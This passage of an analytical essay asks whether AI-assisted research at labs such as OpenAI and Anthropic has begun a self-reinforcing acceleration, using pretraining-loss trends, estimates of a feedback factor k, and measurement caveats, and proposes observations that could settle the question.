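In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before then and 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each further drop of the same size requires multiplying computing power by a larger factor, so steady growth in computing power would make the curve flatten instead.

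The sevenfold increase in the rate is consistent with a loop that has passed its threshold, but the slow line is an average over an uneven period. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than that line falls in three years. It then hardly changed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 almost three years later. At the 2026 rate, a drop of 0.08 takes about half a year. OpenAI had therefore already made one comparably large improvement when AI did very little AI research.

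gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the new drop without any feedback from AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. Once it had fixed the problems, it could apply a backlog of human ideas and unused computing power in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

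AI probably contributed to the drop in loss. Huxiu reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped find insights about pretraining. Pachocki also wrote that AI could conceivably set off an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", as it had in mathematics. That forecast is for advances that would come after the drop that has already occurred. The loss figures can't be used to divide the credit among AI, chips, data and human ideas, because they measure only how good the finished models are.

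The figures may also misrepresent progress. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admitted it had only a small amount of test data.

Loss also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models became far more useful, mostly because of reasoning and other later training, while their loss barely moved. Ivanov measured this effect in models that anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among downloadable models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. About half of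 the progress could therefore continue even if loss stopped falling. So neither the flat nor the steep part of OpenAI's loss curve is a good measure of how fast its AI was improving overall.

### What a doubling implies for k

The measured speed-ups give a rough value for k. If human researchers are treated as the external source and the loop has settled, k equals the share of total progress that AI causes. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 out of every 2 units, so k is 0.4. The table repeats the calculation across METR's range. Its last column uses 50 percent, the upper limit of Tadepalli's estimate.

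| Pace compared with before | k if AI caused 80% of the increase | k if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 times | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2.9 times | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Every value is well below one, but this is weak evidence that AI research is subcritical, because the feedback loop may not have settled. Suppose AI began contributing a year ago, its k has been constant since, and it alone has doubled the pace of research. If a cycle takes a month, twelve rounds of feedback have passed and k is about 0.5. If a cycle takes six months, only two rounds have passed, so the pace is 1 + k + k² times its original level and k is about 0.62. If a cycle takes a year, the pace is 1 + k times its original level, so k is already one.

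The same doubling could therefore come from a loop halfway to the threshold or from one already at it. Telling them apart requires knowing how long a cycle takes, which companies don't routinely publish. gw's reconstruction puts five or six months between OpenAI's last two large pretraining efforts, which would make the middle case the most realistic for improvements that need a new base model. Software changes that don't require new pretraining have shorter cycles.

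Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might meet this definition imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In the settled model, a doubling caused entirely by AI corresponds to a k of 0.5. A doubling is a sensible warning threshold, because a threshold of k = 1 might be crossed only after growth had begun to run away.

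### Why nobody can name the layer

Fermi could predict the layer at which the pile would become critical because he knew how the reciprocal of its activity would change as it grew. AI researchers have no equivalent theory for the many trends they measure. When OpenAI released its models' losses, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a fair criticism of loss as a warning system, since a laboratory might predict next summer's loss fairly accurately and still not know whether a model with that loss could run a research programme.

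Yudkowsky and Soares concluded from such gaps that nobody understands AI well enough to do what Fermi did. Tyrrell, the reader who praised Fermi's well-tested model in 2008, thought that Hanson came closer to having such a model than Yudkowsky did in the debate at the time. Hanson had data on past growth and could say how often the growth rate had changed. But that history covers only a handful of changes, in economies where people did the research. It can be used to estimate how common such changes are, but not what level of AI ability would set one off, and neither man had a measurement comparable to those Fermi made with indium foil.

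Even with good data, apparent acceleration can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose four yearly models score 100, 110, 120 and 140 on an index, so that progress appears to double in the last year. If the index were spaced so that the top model scored 130, the models would rank the same but the acceleration would disappear. Chess ratings and odds of winning also put players in the same order but space them differently. METR's headline result is a pace on an index, so part of the doubling could come from how the index spaces its scores. Days of work saved and computing needed for a fixed result are better guides to feedback because they have more natural units.

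*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if a quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm. Whether growth is singular therefore doesn't depend on whether it is measured in odds or ratings. The choice of scale matters when one measure has a limit and the other doesn't. Loss, for example, can't fall below zero. On the 2026 trend, it would fall from 0.76 to zero in about five years, so the decline has to slow before then whatever happens to AI research.

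Ord also warns against reading too much into a few months of acceleration. Suppose a measure of ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Under the standard growth equation with p above one, it would reach infinity at a finite date. But if the growth rate simply kept rising by ten points a month, ability would outpace any exponential and still be finite on every date. Three months of data fit both patterns, and a longer record wouldn't settle which is right.

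The warning applies to forecasts made after the METR assessment. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly wrote that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Cotra's extrapolation deserves attention because it starts from a measured speed-up, but its weakness is that an acceleration that has happened once need not compound.

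Measurement is also getting harder as AI improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) mention this problem in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Measurements could become least reliable when they matter most, whereas Fermi's neutron counts grew larger and clearer with every layer of the pile.

### Observations that would shift the odds

No observation could settle the matter, but OpenAI's next few losses would be much more informative than another rising benchmark. If gw is right about the backlog, losses should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its stored ideas and unused chips. If AI is now producing the advances, losses could keep falling at the same rate or faster. At the 2026 rate, a model that starts at 0.76 needs about five or six months to reach the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities.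 Others can check that prediction, unlike most claims in this debate. Loss records from other companies would also help, especially from any that rely less on AI for their research.

To help resolve the dispute about experiments, researchers could measure how much AI progress accelerates as their own speed-up rises from ten times towards a hundred. In Greenblatt's model, progress would go from 3.5 to 13 times the old pace, but with the cap it would rise only from 3.6 to 4.8 times. A laboratory could get some evidence sooner by giving one team more AI help but no extra computing, then comparing its discoveries with those of a similar team without the extra help. Counting code or experiments would not be enough, since AI can increase both without producing more good ideas.

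Public contests offer a check that doesn't require a company's permission. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's *Notes* describe a project that sorted the speedrun's improvements by whether humans or AI agents made them. If agents' share rose while the overall pace of improvement stayed the same, AI would be replacing human effort without adding to it. If the pace rose without more people or chips, that would be better evidence of feedback. The contest is tiny compared with a frontier training run, so it can provide little evidence about ideas that work only at scale.

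It would also help if laboratories reported their generation times, as Ord wants, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. A reported fall from six months to six weeks would change the odds more than the same doubling on an index, because there would be more rounds of feedback each year and people would have less time between them. Knowing the length of a cycle would also narrow the estimate of k, which ranged from 0.5 to one in the earlier example only because that length was unknown.

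If each new model speeds up research by a larger factor than the last while staff and computing keep growing at the same rate, r is probably above one over that range. If laboratories hand over more of their research to AI and the pace stays at about double, then either good ideas are running out as fast as AI adds labour, or something other than labour is limiting research.
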